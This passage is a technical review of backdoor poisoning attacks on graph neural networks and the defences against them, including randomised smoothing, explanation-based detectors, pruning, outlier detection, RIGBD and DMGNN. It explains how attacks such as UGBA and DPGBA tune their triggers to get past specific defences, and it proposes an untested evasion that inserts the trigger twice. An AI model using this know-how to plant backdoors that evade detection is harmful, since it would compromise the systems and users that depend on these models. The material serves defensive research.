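Subsampling can work on triggers far larger than the certificate covers. In their comparison of trigger sizes, Zhang and colleagues report that it lowered the ASR on Twitter by 39 percentage points for the 13-node trigger, and accuracy by 2 points. (The 35% above implies a somewhat larger fall in ASR.) The certificate assumes the worst case, in which any sample that contains part of the trigger changes its vote. In practice, a sample contains about eight of the trigger's 78 node pairs, which may be too few to activate the backdoor.

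The protection disappeared when the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph, or 19 nodes. The undefended attack succeeded on 90% of graphs, and subsampling lowered that by less than one percentage point. Each sample held about 17 of the trigger's 171 pairs, apparently enough for the model to detect it. A guarantee for three nodes could not predict where between 13 and 19 nodes the defence would stop working. The defender could not easily fix this by tuning, because keeping more pairs raised both accuracy and the attack success rate, and taking more than ten samples made almost no difference.

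In 2022 Yang, De Vel and colleagues tested subsampling on a different kind of trigger. Their attack, TRAP, adds or deletes up to five edges anywhere in a graph. The attacker trains a substitute model, calculates which edge changes would move that model's prediction furthest towards the target label, and makes those changes. Poisoning the training data with these graphs plants a backdoor even in models the attacker has never seen. The changes differ from graph to graph and need not form a connected shape, so there is no obvious pattern for a density search or a search for a repeated subgraph to find.

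They kept 10% of the pairs, as Zhang and colleagues had, but took only ten samples of each graph. The table compares a standard GNN with and without the defence.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the clean model, without and with subsampling | ASR, without and with subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN (molecules) | 67%, 51% | 96%, 28% |
| Fingerprint | 82%, 81% | 72%, 64% |
| PROTEINS | 72%, 41% | 78%, 61% |
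| WinMal (Windows programs) | 83%, 78% | 76%, 66% |

The defence greatly reduced ASR only on FRANKENSTEIN, but it also made that model less accurate than always choosing the more common class, which would be right about 55% of the time. The defended PROTEINS model was also less accurate than this baseline, which is about 60% for that dataset. On Fingerprint and WinMal, the defended models remained useful, but the backdoor still worked.

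Yang, De Vel and colleagues say the attack survives because the trigger is small and random sampling cannot completely destroy it. This is hard to reconcile with the certificate, since the fewer pairs a trigger changes, the more samples miss it. With 100 unanimous votes, an average PROTEINS graph would have a certificate covering five changed pairs. Ten votes cannot certify even one changed pair at 99.9% confidence, so the experiment tested the voting but not the guarantee.

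Ordinary mistakes probably account for part of the remaining ASR. The backdoored PROTEINS model classified only 40% of clean graphs correctly. If the test set had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, that model must have given the target label to at least 32% of the other class's clean graphs. The paper doesn't report this rate for the defended models, so the 61% cannot be attributed to the backdoor alone.

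A defence that makes a detector less accurate can help an attacker, because the detector may then miss malicious inputs even without the backdoor's trigger. *PoisonedGNN* (2023) attacks GNNs used in hardware security, including GNN4TJ, which looks for malicious circuits hidden in chip designs. Randomised smoothing made the clean version of GNN4TJ less accurate, and the attack still succeeded in 100% of the cases tested.

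Later defences kept using voting and random deletion even after these results. *Defense-as-a-Service* keeps the majority vote but uses clustering to choose which parts of a graph to sample, and some node-level defences drop edges at random to find poisoned nodes. Researchers also routinely test new attacks against randomised smoothing. *BadImplant* did so in January 2026, using a version that adds small amounts of noise to node features.

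## 2022 to 2023: scoring graphs by how much one subgraph explains the prediction

Random deletion removes ordinary edges as readily as trigger edges. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of researchers tried to target triggers more precisely with explanation tools, which estimate what parts of an input led to a model's answer. They expected triggered graphs to be identifiable because the model's answer would depend almost entirely on one small subgraph.

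### How an explanation tool finds the important edges

An explanation tool takes a trained model, a graph and the model's prediction for that graph, and scores each edge by its importance to the prediction. The highest-scoring edges and the nodes they join form the explanatory subgraph.

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a widely used tool of that name. It works in five steps:

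1. Give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly messages pass along that edge.
2. Run the model on the masked graph and calculate the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the original prediction. The loss is near zero if the model still makes that prediction confidently.
3. Add a penalty for large masks and another for values that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1.
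4. Adjust the mask values slightly to lower the total, and repeat many times.
5. Discard the edges with low values. In the version that *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes, the tool keeps the *k* highest-scoring edges.

The penalties push an edge's value towards 0 unless the prediction depends on that edge. In graph classification, the remaining edges do not have to be connected to one another.

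Jiang and Li used integrated gradients instead. This technique moves gradually from a baseline, such as the graph with all its edges switched off, to the real graph, adding up how strongly the prediction responds to each edge along the way. Like GNNExplainer, the technique explains one prediction at a time, which suits triggers that differ from graph to graph. Sui and colleagues later chose single-prediction explanations for the same reason, and used counterfactual ones to find poisoned nodes.

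### Fidelity, infidelity and the explainability score

Jiang and Li's detector relies on two existing measures of explanation quality. Fidelity is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the defender deletes the explanatory subgraph. Infidelity is the fall when the defender keeps only that subgraph. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls them Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says the first measures whether the subgraph is necessary for the prediction and the second whether it is sufficient.

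Let *p*(*G*) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the whole graph *G*. If *S* is the explanatory subgraph and *G* ∖ *S* is the rest, then

$$\text{Fidelity} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Infidelity} = p(G) - p(S)$$

Jiang and Li expect a triggered graph to have high fidelity and low infidelity, so they subtract one from the other to get the explainability score (ES):

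$$ES = \text{Fidelity} - \text{Infidelity} = p(S) - p(G \setminus S)$$

The probability for the whole graph cancels out, so the score compares how well the subgraph supports the prediction with how well the rest of the graph does. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In an example with invented numbers, two molecules have ten edges each, and the model labels both "harmless", the attacker's target label. Each molecule's explanatory subgraph contains its four most important edges. In the triggered molecule, three of those four edges belong to the trigger.

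| | Clean molecule | Triggered molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "harmless", whole graph | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability without the subgraph | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Probability from the subgraph alone | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Infidelity | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Explainability score | −0.15 | 0.70 |

Evidence for the clean molecule's label is spread across its structure, so the top four edges support the prediction less well than the other six do. In the triggered molecule, the top four edges provide nearly all the support.

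### From the score to a defence

The threshold is the highest score in the clean validation set. If an incoming graph reaches it, Jiang and Li delete the edges of the explanatory subgraph and have the model classify what remains. Other graphs go to the model unchanged.

If the highest validation score in the example were 0.40, the defence would leave the clean molecule unchanged and cut four edges from the triggered one. The probability of "harmless" would fall to 0.20, and the model would label the triggered molecule "toxic".

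The defender still has to decide how many edges count as important. Cutting too few may leave a working trigger, while cutting too many damages the molecule. Jiang and Li estimate the right number from the spread of the importance values. A small trigger concentrates importance on a few edges that stand far above the rest, whereas a large trigger shares it among many edges of similar importance. They measure the spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ. They use this value as the sparsity, the share of edges left out of the explanatory subgraph:

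$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edges in the subgraph}}{\text{all edges}}, \qquad c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose the three trigger edges each have an importance of 0.9 and the other seven edges each have 0.3. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the coefficient of variation is 0.57. The defence cuts a share of the edges equal to one minus this coefficient, which is 43%, or about four edges. If six of the ten edges belonged to the trigger, the coefficient would fall to 0.45 and the defence would cut five or six edges, so the cut grows with the trigger, as it should.

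The formula gives an impossible value when the explanation is very clear. If the seven ordinary edges had zero importance, the coefficient would be about 1.5, but sparsity cannot exceed 1. Jiang and Li say they keep the coefficient between 0 and 1 but don't explain how. Capping it at 1 would leave no edges to cut when the trigger is easiest to see.

The rule could also push the scores of clean graphs towards those of triggered ones. Jiang and Li observe that importance is spread across more edges in clean graphs than in triggered ones. Evenly spread importance gives a low coefficient and therefore a large subgraph. If five edges of a clean molecule had an importance of 0.6 and the other five 0.4, the coefficient would be 0.2, and the subgraph would contain eight of the ten edges. Eight edges will usually support a prediction better than the remaining two, which raises the score. More generally,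 *FlowX* (2022) notes that sparser explanations tend to have lower fidelity and higher infidelity.

Fixing the share of edges would not entirely solve this. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a later survey with the same main title as the 2020 one, warns that a given sparsity affects different inputs differently, so comparing their fidelity is unfair. Using a single threshold for all graphs relies on that comparison.

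### What Jiang and Li found

Jiang and Li tested the defence on the AIDS, Bitcoin and MUTAG datasets. MUTAG contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They used two common GNN designs, GraphConv and GIN, and varied the trigger's size, its density and the poisoning rate. Triggered graphs generally scored much higher than clean ones.

In one MUTAG setting, the defence cut the attack success rate from 0.77 to 0.05. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training graphs, using a trigger with 20% as many nodes as the average graph and a density of 0.8. In some other settings, the rate fell to zero. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean graphs by 0.04 in one AIDS setting.

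Jiang and Li argue that false alarms do little damage because a clean graph usually has several features that support its label, just as a classifier can recognise a cat whose ears are covered. That argument is weaker if the sparsity rule removes most of the graph's edges.

Most of the triggered graphs that the detector missed were sparse. When a graph has few edges, each one matters to the prediction, so a trigger's edges stand out less. Deleting them also does more damage to the graph. This is a serious limitation for chemistry, since the average MUTAG molecule has only 18 atoms and 20 bonds.

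### XGBD: screening training graphs without a trusted set

Guan and colleagues had no clean validation set, so they began with an observation from image research that models often learn poisoned samples sooner than clean ones because the trigger is an easy shortcut. A defender could therefore flag the samples with the lowest loss early in training.

Identifying poisoned examples by their low loss early in training worked poorly on graphs. With 10% of the training graphs poisoned, Guan and colleagues flagged the tenth with the lowest loss after one pass through the data. Only 29% of the flagged graphs were poisoned in the AIDS dataset, and 38% in ENZYMES. Jiang and Li had seen a model with only 4,611 parameters learn the trigger late, with its accuracy on clean graphs peaking while the attack success rate was still low. When the model had 27,973 parameters, the two rose almost together. How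 early a model learns the trigger therefore seems to depend partly on its size.

XGBD, short for explanation-guided backdoor detection, measures the loss on an explanatory subgraph instead of on the whole graph:

1. Train a helper model on the suspect data, solely for use in detection.
2. Find a small explanatory subgraph for each training graph. The default tool, SubgraphX, scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, which averages its contribution to the prediction over different combinations with other parts of the graph.
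3. Add the neighbours of the subgraph's nodes, along with the edges that join them to it, in case the tool found only part of the trigger.
4. Give the expanded subgraph to the helper model as if it were a complete graph, and calculate the loss for the label recorded in the dataset.
5. Flag the training graph as poisoned if that loss is at most a threshold τ, which Guan and colleagues set to 0.00001.

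A loss of 0.00001 corresponds to a probability of about 0.99999. If the helper model assigns the recorded label that probability from a trigger alone, XGBD flags the graph. A small piece of a clean graph should produce a lower probability. For instance, a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, far above the threshold.

Like infidelity, this loss measures whether the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. XGBD does not test whether the subgraph is also necessary, whereas Jiang and Li's score uses fidelity to test this.

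Guan and colleagues also changed how the helper model learns. Ordinary training pushes the loss on every graph towards zero, which would eventually make the model confident about clean graphs too. They instead minimise the average of

$$(\ell - \gamma)^2$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on one graph and γ is 0.5. This "trap loss" is smallest when ℓ is 0.5, or a probability of about 0.61, so it should hold most graphs at moderate confidence. Guan and colleagues expect poisoned graphs to escape the trap because the trigger is so easy to learn. Nothing in the formula exempts them, however, since an ordinary loss of 0 incurs the same penalty as a loss of 1. Whether poisoned graphs escape has to be settled by experiment.

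### How well XGBD separated the graphs

Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training graphs in AIDS, ENZYMES and a 188-graph version of MUTAG. They used a GIN model and three attacks: a random subgraph trigger, the fitted triggers of GTA, and an attack that uses GNNExplainer to choose which nodes to replace.

They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned graph as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUC doesn't depend on a detection threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table compares XGBD with Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses the training loss but no explanations, and with a version of Jiang and Li's method.

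| Dataset | Attack | XGBD | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Jiang and Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Random subgraph | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MUTAG | Explanation-based | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MUTAG | GTA | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| AIDS | Random subgraph | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| AIDS | Explanation-based | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| AIDS | GTA | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ENZYMES | Random subgraph | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
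| ENZYMES | Explanation-based | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| ENZYMES | GTA | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

XGBD had the highest AUC on MUTAG and ENZYMES, but on AIDS the simpler method equalled or beat it. XGBD's detection accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98, but a detector that flagged nothing would score about 0.90.

Guan and colleagues tested a modified version of Jiang and Li's method, so its low figures are not a direct test of the original defence. They replaced integrated gradients with GNNExplainer and applied the score to training graphs, whereas Jiang and Li had designed it for incoming graphs.

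The explanation-based attack also has more than one version. Guan and colleagues replaced the most important nodes with the trigger, while Yang and colleagues describe the original attack on graph classification as replacing the least important ones. *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) compared the two placements for feature triggers in node classification and found that the least important position generally worked better. Guan and colleagues may therefore have tested the weaker version.

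Most of XGBD's improvement came from the explanatory subgraphs. In a test that added the components one by one, they raised the AUC from 0.81 with the training loss alone to 0.92. Adding the neighbours raised it to 0.93, and adding the trap loss raised it to 0.94, but these last two gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

The size limit on the explanatory subgraph would be hard to choose in practice. Guan and colleagues set it to 4 for MUTAG and AIDS and 6 for ENZYMES. Their triggers were 20% of the size of the average graph, or about 3.6, 3.1 and 6.5 nodes respectively, so the limits were close to the trigger's real size, which a defender would not know. The MUTAG results are somewhat reassuring, because detection still worked for triggers between 15% and 40% of the graph and became steadier as they grew.

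The threshold τ raises a similar problem. Guan and colleagues chose a very small value after seeing that poisoned subgraphs had losses near zero and clean ones had much larger losses. A defender who doesn't know which graphs are poisoned cannot make that comparison. Accuracy was stable for a wide range of thresholds below 0.01, but Guan and colleagues left setting τ automatically to future work.

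SubgraphX is also slow. It takes about 88 seconds for each ENZYMES graph, so processing all 600 one at a time would take nearly 15 hours. PGExplainer, another explanation tool, would take about 11 minutes.

### When the trigger does not dominate

Jiang and Li's method and XGBD both assume that a trigger dominates the prediction. *E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar difference in importance between malicious and ordinary edges to prune graphs step by step.

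Some direct evidence supports the assumption. Guan and colleagues show examples from MUTAG in which the explanatory subgraphs closely match triggers of three and four nodes. Xu and colleagues used GNNExplainer to check which features a backdoored node classifier relied on, and it usually recovered the trigger's features when the attack had succeeded. In one case it also recovered them when the attack had failed because the model still recognised the original features, so a trigger can be important without deciding the outcome.

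Clean-label attacks weaken the assumption further, because their poisoned samples already contain evidence for the target label, so the model relies less on the trigger. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) adapted several node classification attacks to leave labels unchanged. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12% to 42% of the three most important nodes for poisoned samples, depending on the attack, yet the attack with the 42% share succeeded on about 68% of test nodes.

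When Downer and colleagues later compared both methods by F1 score, each did worst on triggers of three or four nodes that imitate common graph patterns. Triggers this small have few edges, and their shapes may also occur naturally.

An attacker could also evade Jiang and Li's score by inserting the trigger twice. Suppose the explanatory subgraph contains one copy and the rest of the graph contains the other. If either copy alone produces the target label with a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and the graph passes as clean. *Zorro* (2021) shows that a prediction can have several explanations with high fidelity, so a defender cannot assume there is only one subgraph to find. XGBD should be less vulnerable, because one copy would still produce a very low loss. Neither Jiang and Li's paper nor the XGBD paper tests this attack.

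The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a clean graph's prediction depends on a single pattern. Ying and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to an ordinary model trained on a larger version of MUTAG, with 4,337 molecules. It identified carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to cause mutations. If a model labels a molecule "mutagenic" almost entirely because of one NO₂ group, that molecule has the high fidelity and low infidelity expected of a triggered graph. Jiang and Li's defence could then cut the group's bonds, causing the model to label a dangerous molecule safe. XGBD could discard the molecule from the training data, and the model would lose a useful example of what makes molecules mutagenic.

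The same molecule would cause a different problem in Jiang and Li's validation set, where the highest score sets the threshold. Suppose 49 of 50 trusted molecules score below 0.40, but one that depends on an NO₂ group scores 0.75. The threshold becomes 0.75, and the triggered molecule from the earlier example, which scores 0.70, passes unchanged. Checking more trusted graphs lowers the false alarm rate, but each added graph can raise the threshold and never lower it, so the detector may miss more triggers.

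Downer and colleagues set thresholds at percentiles of the trusted scores so that the thresholds don't depend on one graph. They tested this on a detector that combines the explainability score with six other measures. Against random triggers, the detector's average F1 was 0.80 with thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, but only 0.39 with thresholds at the most extreme trusted values. The 75th percentile would not work as a threshold for the explainability score alone, because about a quarter of clean graphs would exceed it.

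## 2023 to 2025: finding poisoned nodes and trigger edges in a training graph

Jiang and Li's method and XGBD protect predictions about whole graphs. For node classification, where victims and clean nodes share one large training graph, researchers developed five defences between 2023 and 2025: Prune, outlier detection, RIGBD, DMGNN and DShield. All five assume the defender holds the whole graph and trains the model, but does not know which nodes are victims or which class is the target.

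In most tests, researchers set aside 20% of the nodes and train on a poisoned version of the rest. They then attach triggers to half of the held-out nodes to measure the attack success rate (ASR), and use the other half to measure clean accuracy. Three attacks appear in nearly every comparison. GTA fits a trigger to each victim node but does not hide it. UGBA is designed to get past Prune, and DPGBA is designed to get past outlier detection.

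### Prune: cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* introduces both Prune and UGBA, the attack that defeats it. Prune relies on homophily, the similarity of linked nodes. A trigger generator that is trained only to change predictions has no reason to respect it, so its edges often join dissimilar nodes. Prune measures similarity by the cosine between two nodes' features:

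$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\| \, \|x_v\|}$$

In Cora, each feature is 1 if a paper contains a certain word and 0 otherwise. The numerator of the fraction is the number of words two papers share, and the denominator is the square root of the product of their word counts.

Suppose a victim paper contains 9 of the listed words. It cites a paper that contains 16, and the two share 3, so their similarity is 3 / (3 × 4) = 0.25. One of the attacker's nodes contains 25 words but shares only 1 with the victim, so their similarity is 1 / (3 × 5) = 0.07. With a threshold of 0.1, the defender keeps the citation and cuts the trigger's edge.

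In the tests, the threshold is set to remove about 10% of all edges, which makes it roughly 0.1 for Cora, 0.2 for PubMed, 0.4 for Flickr (a network of images) and 0.8 for OGB-arxiv. A variant, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each removed edge, since a victim's label is probably false.

With 2,400 victims in OGB-arxiv, Prune reduced GTA's ASR from 95% to 1%. It was less effective against a cruder attack that draws trigger features at random from a distribution fitted to real nodes, reducing the ASR from 71% to 31%. Prune+LD reduced it to 15%.

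### How UGBA gets past the threshold

UGBA trains a generator that reads a victim's features and produces trigger nodes to match them. For every edge inside the trigger, and for the edge that joins it to the victim, training adds a penalty of

$$\max(0, \; T - \mathrm{sim}(u, v))$$

where *T* is the similarity the attacker wants. With *T* at 0.5, the trigger edge in the example would incur a penalty of 0.43, while an edge with a similarity of 0.6 would incur none. The attacker also trains a substitute model on the poisoned graph, and adjusts the generator until its triggers push that model towards the target class.

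UGBA's edges avoid pruning if their similarity exceeds the defender's threshold. Against Prune+LD, the attack needed a *T* above 0.2 on PubMed and above 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, which are the defence's thresholds on those datasets. Raising the threshold would help little, because UGBA's edges are about as similar as ordinary ones and the defence would cut both.

UGBA kept an ASR of 90% to 99% against Prune on four datasets, while GTA's fell to 28% or less. Yuan and colleagues say Prune failed because UGBA's designers optimised the attack specifically against it. UGBA also needs few victims (160 were enough in OGB-arxiv) because it picks nodes that are typical of their class and have few neighbours.

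### Outlier detection, and triggers that are not outliers

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores how large the numbers are. A trigger node with features (30, 40) has a similarity of 1 to a victim with features (3, 4), yet it contributes ten times as much as the victim to the average that message passing computes. Zhang, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's triggers have unusually large features. They argue that a model learns unusual triggers more easily, so a generator with no limit on feature size tends towards extreme values.

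Their defence uses DOMINANT, an existing outlier detector built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and connections into a short code and then tries to rebuild them. Most nodes are ordinary, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild those well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. The defender deletes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors and trains the classifier on the rest. On PubMed, with 40 victims, the ASR fell from 87% to zero for GTA and from 92% to zero for UGBA, and clean accuracy barely changed.

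DPGBA uses the same idea for the attack. The attacker trains a detector to tell trigger nodes from clean ones, and trains the generator to evade it. The resulting triggers are in-distribution, with features that resemble clean data in both size and direction, so an autoencoder rebuilds them about as well as it does ordinary nodes. Because these triggers lack the shortcut that extreme features provide, DPGBA's training also makes them easier to memorise and moves the victims' representations closer to those of the target class.

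*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared both defences on all three attacks. Each cell gives the ASR for Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, in that order.

| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99%, 93%, 75% | 18%, 28%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| UGBA | 99%, 96%, 99% | 99%, 93%, 93% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| DPGBA | 98%, 99%, 96% | 92%, 89%, 90% | 94%, 91%, 93% |

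The Prune figures for GTA and UGBA match those in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* to two decimal places, although that work used fewer victims and averaged results over three GNN designs. The figures were probably taken from that paper. The differences in the table are still large enough to support the conclusion that a defence which inspects trigger features fails once the attacker includes the same inspection in training.

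### RIGBD: watching predictions while edges disappear

In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues also introduce RIGBD, which relies on a trigger's effect on predictions rather than its appearance. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so cutting the edge between a victim node and its trigger should sharply change the victim's prediction, even if the trigger nodes look ordinary.

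The obvious test is to remove one edge at a time and see which predictions change. This is slow on dense graphs, and it fails when two edges join the trigger to the victim, because the trigger still works through whichever edge remains. RIGBD removes many edges at once:

1. Train a model on the poisoned graph, backdoor included, and record its prediction for each labelled node.
2. Delete every edge with probability β, normally 0.5, and record the predictions again. If a node loses all its neighbours, restore them.
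3. Repeat the second step *K* times, normally 20.
4. Give each node a score for how far its predictions moved.

The score adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original class probabilities $p_i$ and those in each round, $p_i^k$. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate:

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_i^k), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

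Take a victim with one trigger edge and a model with two classes. With the trigger attached, the model gives the target class a probability of 0.95. Without it, the probability is 0.05. Each round in which the edge disappears adds

$$0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65$$

If each edge has a 50% chance of being dropped, the trigger edge should be dropped in about five of the ten rounds, giving a score of about 13. The chance that it survives all ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. A clean node whose top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 scores only 0.01 per round, or 0.1 in total.

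If two edges join the trigger to the victim, they disappear together in a quarter of rounds. The expected score is still about 6.6, far above the clean node's.

These invented scores are close to what Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured over ten rounds. Victims in Cora averaged 12.7, while clean nodes with one to three neighbours averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. On OGB-arxiv, random dropping took 0.09 seconds, while testing edges one by one took 43 seconds.

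The gap was narrower in graphs without homophily. In Texas, a small network of this kind, victims averaged 4.1 and clean nodes with two neighbours averaged 1.5.

### What the theorems assume and prove

RIGBD's detection model represents each node using only its neighbours' features, so that dropping edges at random does not change the representation on average. In the earlier example, node *v* has the feature 1 and neighbours with features 2 and 6, so its representation is their average, 4. If each edge has an even chance of being dropped, four outcomes are equally likely: both neighbours remain (4), only the first remains (2), only the second remains (6), or both are dropped and RIGBD restores them (4). The mean of these is still 4. If *v*'s own feature were included, the original average would be 3 and the mean after dropping would be 2.75, because losing neighbours gives more weight to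 *v* itself.

In their first theorem, Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that the expected output of one such layer for a clean node is the same before and after random dropping. They assume that a node's features are drawn from a distribution that depends on the node's class, are independent of one another, and do not exceed a limit *B* in size.

The second theorem limits how far any single round can stray from that expectation. If *M* is the number of features, $d_k$ the number of neighbours that remain in round *k*, and ρ(*W*) the most that the layer's weights can stretch a list of numbers, then

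$$P\left(\|h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\| \ge t\right) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d_k t^2}{2\rho(W)^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

The proof also assumes that all nodes have the same number of neighbours. The bound shrinks as $d_k$ grows, so well-connected clean nodes should be steadier, but it is almost uninformative for sparse graphs. Cora has 1,443 features and an average of four neighbours per node, and dropping half the edges leaves about two. With those values, the bound is above 1 even for the largest distance the features could produce, and a probability can never exceed 1.

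The third theorem shows by simple counting that a single trigger edge should disappear in *K*β rounds. None of the three theorems proves that a victim's *prediction* will change when the edge is removed. That claim rests on experiments and on the argument that a backdoored model must behave normally without the trigger. The argument also requires a trigger edge, so RIGBD has nothing to remove when the trigger is a change to the victim's own features. Its successors in 2026 address this weakness.

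### From suspicious nodes to a robust model

RIGBD sorts the labelled nodes from highest to lowest score and takes the top node's label as the target class. It then moves down the list until two nodes in a row have some other label, and flags every node above that pair. If the labels run A, A, A, B, A, A, C, B, the target class is A and RIGBD flags the first six nodes, including the B. In a clean graph, the highest-scoring nodes tend to come from a mix of classes, so the search should stop early.

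The defender could delete the flagged nodes and retrain, but a few missed victims would be enough to restore the backdoor. RIGBD leaves them in the graph with their triggers attached, and trains a new model to give them a *low* probability of the target class. If *S* is the set of flagged nodes, $f(v)_{y_t}$ the probability of the target class and *L* the ordinary loss, the new model minimises

$$\sum_{v_i \in S} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} + \sum_{v_j \notin S} L(f(v_j), y_j)$$

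The first sum trains the model to treat a trigger as evidence against the target class, and this also works on similar triggers that RIGBD missed. In one test on OGB-arxiv, Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped only 10% of edges in each of two rounds. At those settings, a single trigger edge has a 19% chance of being dropped at least once, and RIGBD found 17% of the victims. Deleting those victims and retraining left an ASR of around 80%, while training against them reduced it to 1.9%.

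The next table gives RIGBD's results with the normal settings. Each cell shows the ASR, then clean accuracy, with the undefended model's accuracy in brackets, all as percentages. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 75% to 100%. Citeseer is another citation network, and Physics links researchers who have written papers together.

| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.00; 83.7 (82.6) | 0.01; 84.8 (83.4) | 0.01; 85.2 (83.3) |
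| Citeseer | 0.34; 74.1 (73.7) | 0.00; 73.8 (74.7) | 0.33; 73.8 (74.1) |
| PubMed | 0.01; 84.3 (85.2) | 0.01; 85.1 (84.6) | 0.03; 84.6 (85.2) |
| Physics | 0.32; 95.1 (89.3) | 0.12; 95.7 (95.9) | 0.21; 95.8 (95.6) |
| Flickr | 0.00; 44.2 (41.2) | 0.00; 43.7 (44.7) | 0.00; 43.8 (44.9) |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.01; 66.5 (65.8) | 0.01; 65.2 (64.0) | 0.00; 65.2 (65.7) |

The final model uses every edge, so it keeps its accuracy. Randomised smoothing also drops edges, but it combines the predictions from the reduced graphs by vote. On Cora, it left DPGBA with an ASR of 51% and lowered accuracy from 83% to 70%.

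RIGBD's ASR of 0.01% is lower than a model with no backdoor would have. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a model on Cora without any triggers, then attached DPGBA's triggers to test nodes. The model gave 35% of these nodes the target label, because the triggers imitate the neighbours of target-class nodes. RIGBD's lower rate means that its model has learned to avoid giving triggered nodes the target label, but does not show that it labels them correctly.

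### DMGNN: searching for the change that flips a prediction

Sui and colleagues make that objection to RIGBD. Their own defence, DMGNN, tries to remove the trigger so that the model can predict the victim's original label again. It begins with a counterfactual explanation, a small change to a graph that makes the model predict a different class. Removing the trigger from a victim is such a change, whether or not the trigger's features look unusual.

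DMGNN finds these changes by diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. It adds and deletes edges at random in a series of steps until little of the original structure remains, then trains a second network to rebuild a plausible graph from the noisy one. Two losses guide the rebuilding. The counterfactual loss is

$$L_c = -\log\left(1 - f(\bar{G})_{\hat{y}}\right)$$

where $f(\bar{G})_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability that the classifier gives the rebuilt graph its original predicted label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 2.3. If it is 0.1, the loss is only 0.1, so training favours graphs that change the prediction. A distribution loss, $L_d$, keeps the rebuilt graph close to the original. The total is $\lambda L_c + L_d$, with λ set to 0.1.

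The defender also has to identify the target class. DMGNN takes the explanatory subgraphs it found for one class and adds them to samples of other classes. If the class is the target, the subgraphs contain triggers and should consistently flip the other samples to that class. Features that are merely typical of a class should do so less reliably.

A single node can have several counterfactual explanations, and deleting the wrong one would damage the graph while leaving the trigger in place. DMGNN narrows the choice by reverse sampling. It starts from a random graph in which each possible edge has an even chance of existing, and repeatedly removes noise, favouring steps that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class. When that confidence reaches 0.9, the candidate should closely resemble the trigger. DMGNN then deletes the candidate whose removal makes the model most confident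 in some other class.

Sui and colleagues tested DMGNN against GTA, whose triggers are outliers, and DPGBA, whose triggers are in-distribution. The table lists results for no defence, RIGBD and DMGNN, in that order.

| Dataset | ASR under GTA | ASR under DPGBA | Clean accuracy under DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90%, 5.9%, 0.5% | 96%, 12.3%, 1.4% | 82.7%, 79.9%, 81.1% |
| PubMed | 86%, 6.3%, 0.9% | 90%, 11.8%, 2.1% | 85.3%, 78.5%, 81.9% |
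| Flickr | 88%, 7.9%, 1.3% | 92%, 12.8%, 2.5% | 45.6%, 40.8%, 43.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 91%, 6.5%, 0.7% | 95%, 11.4%, 1.3% | 67.7%, 60.3%, 64.9% |

In-distribution triggers were harder to remove than outliers, but the difference was small. UGBA's ASR fell to between 0.9% and 1.7%.

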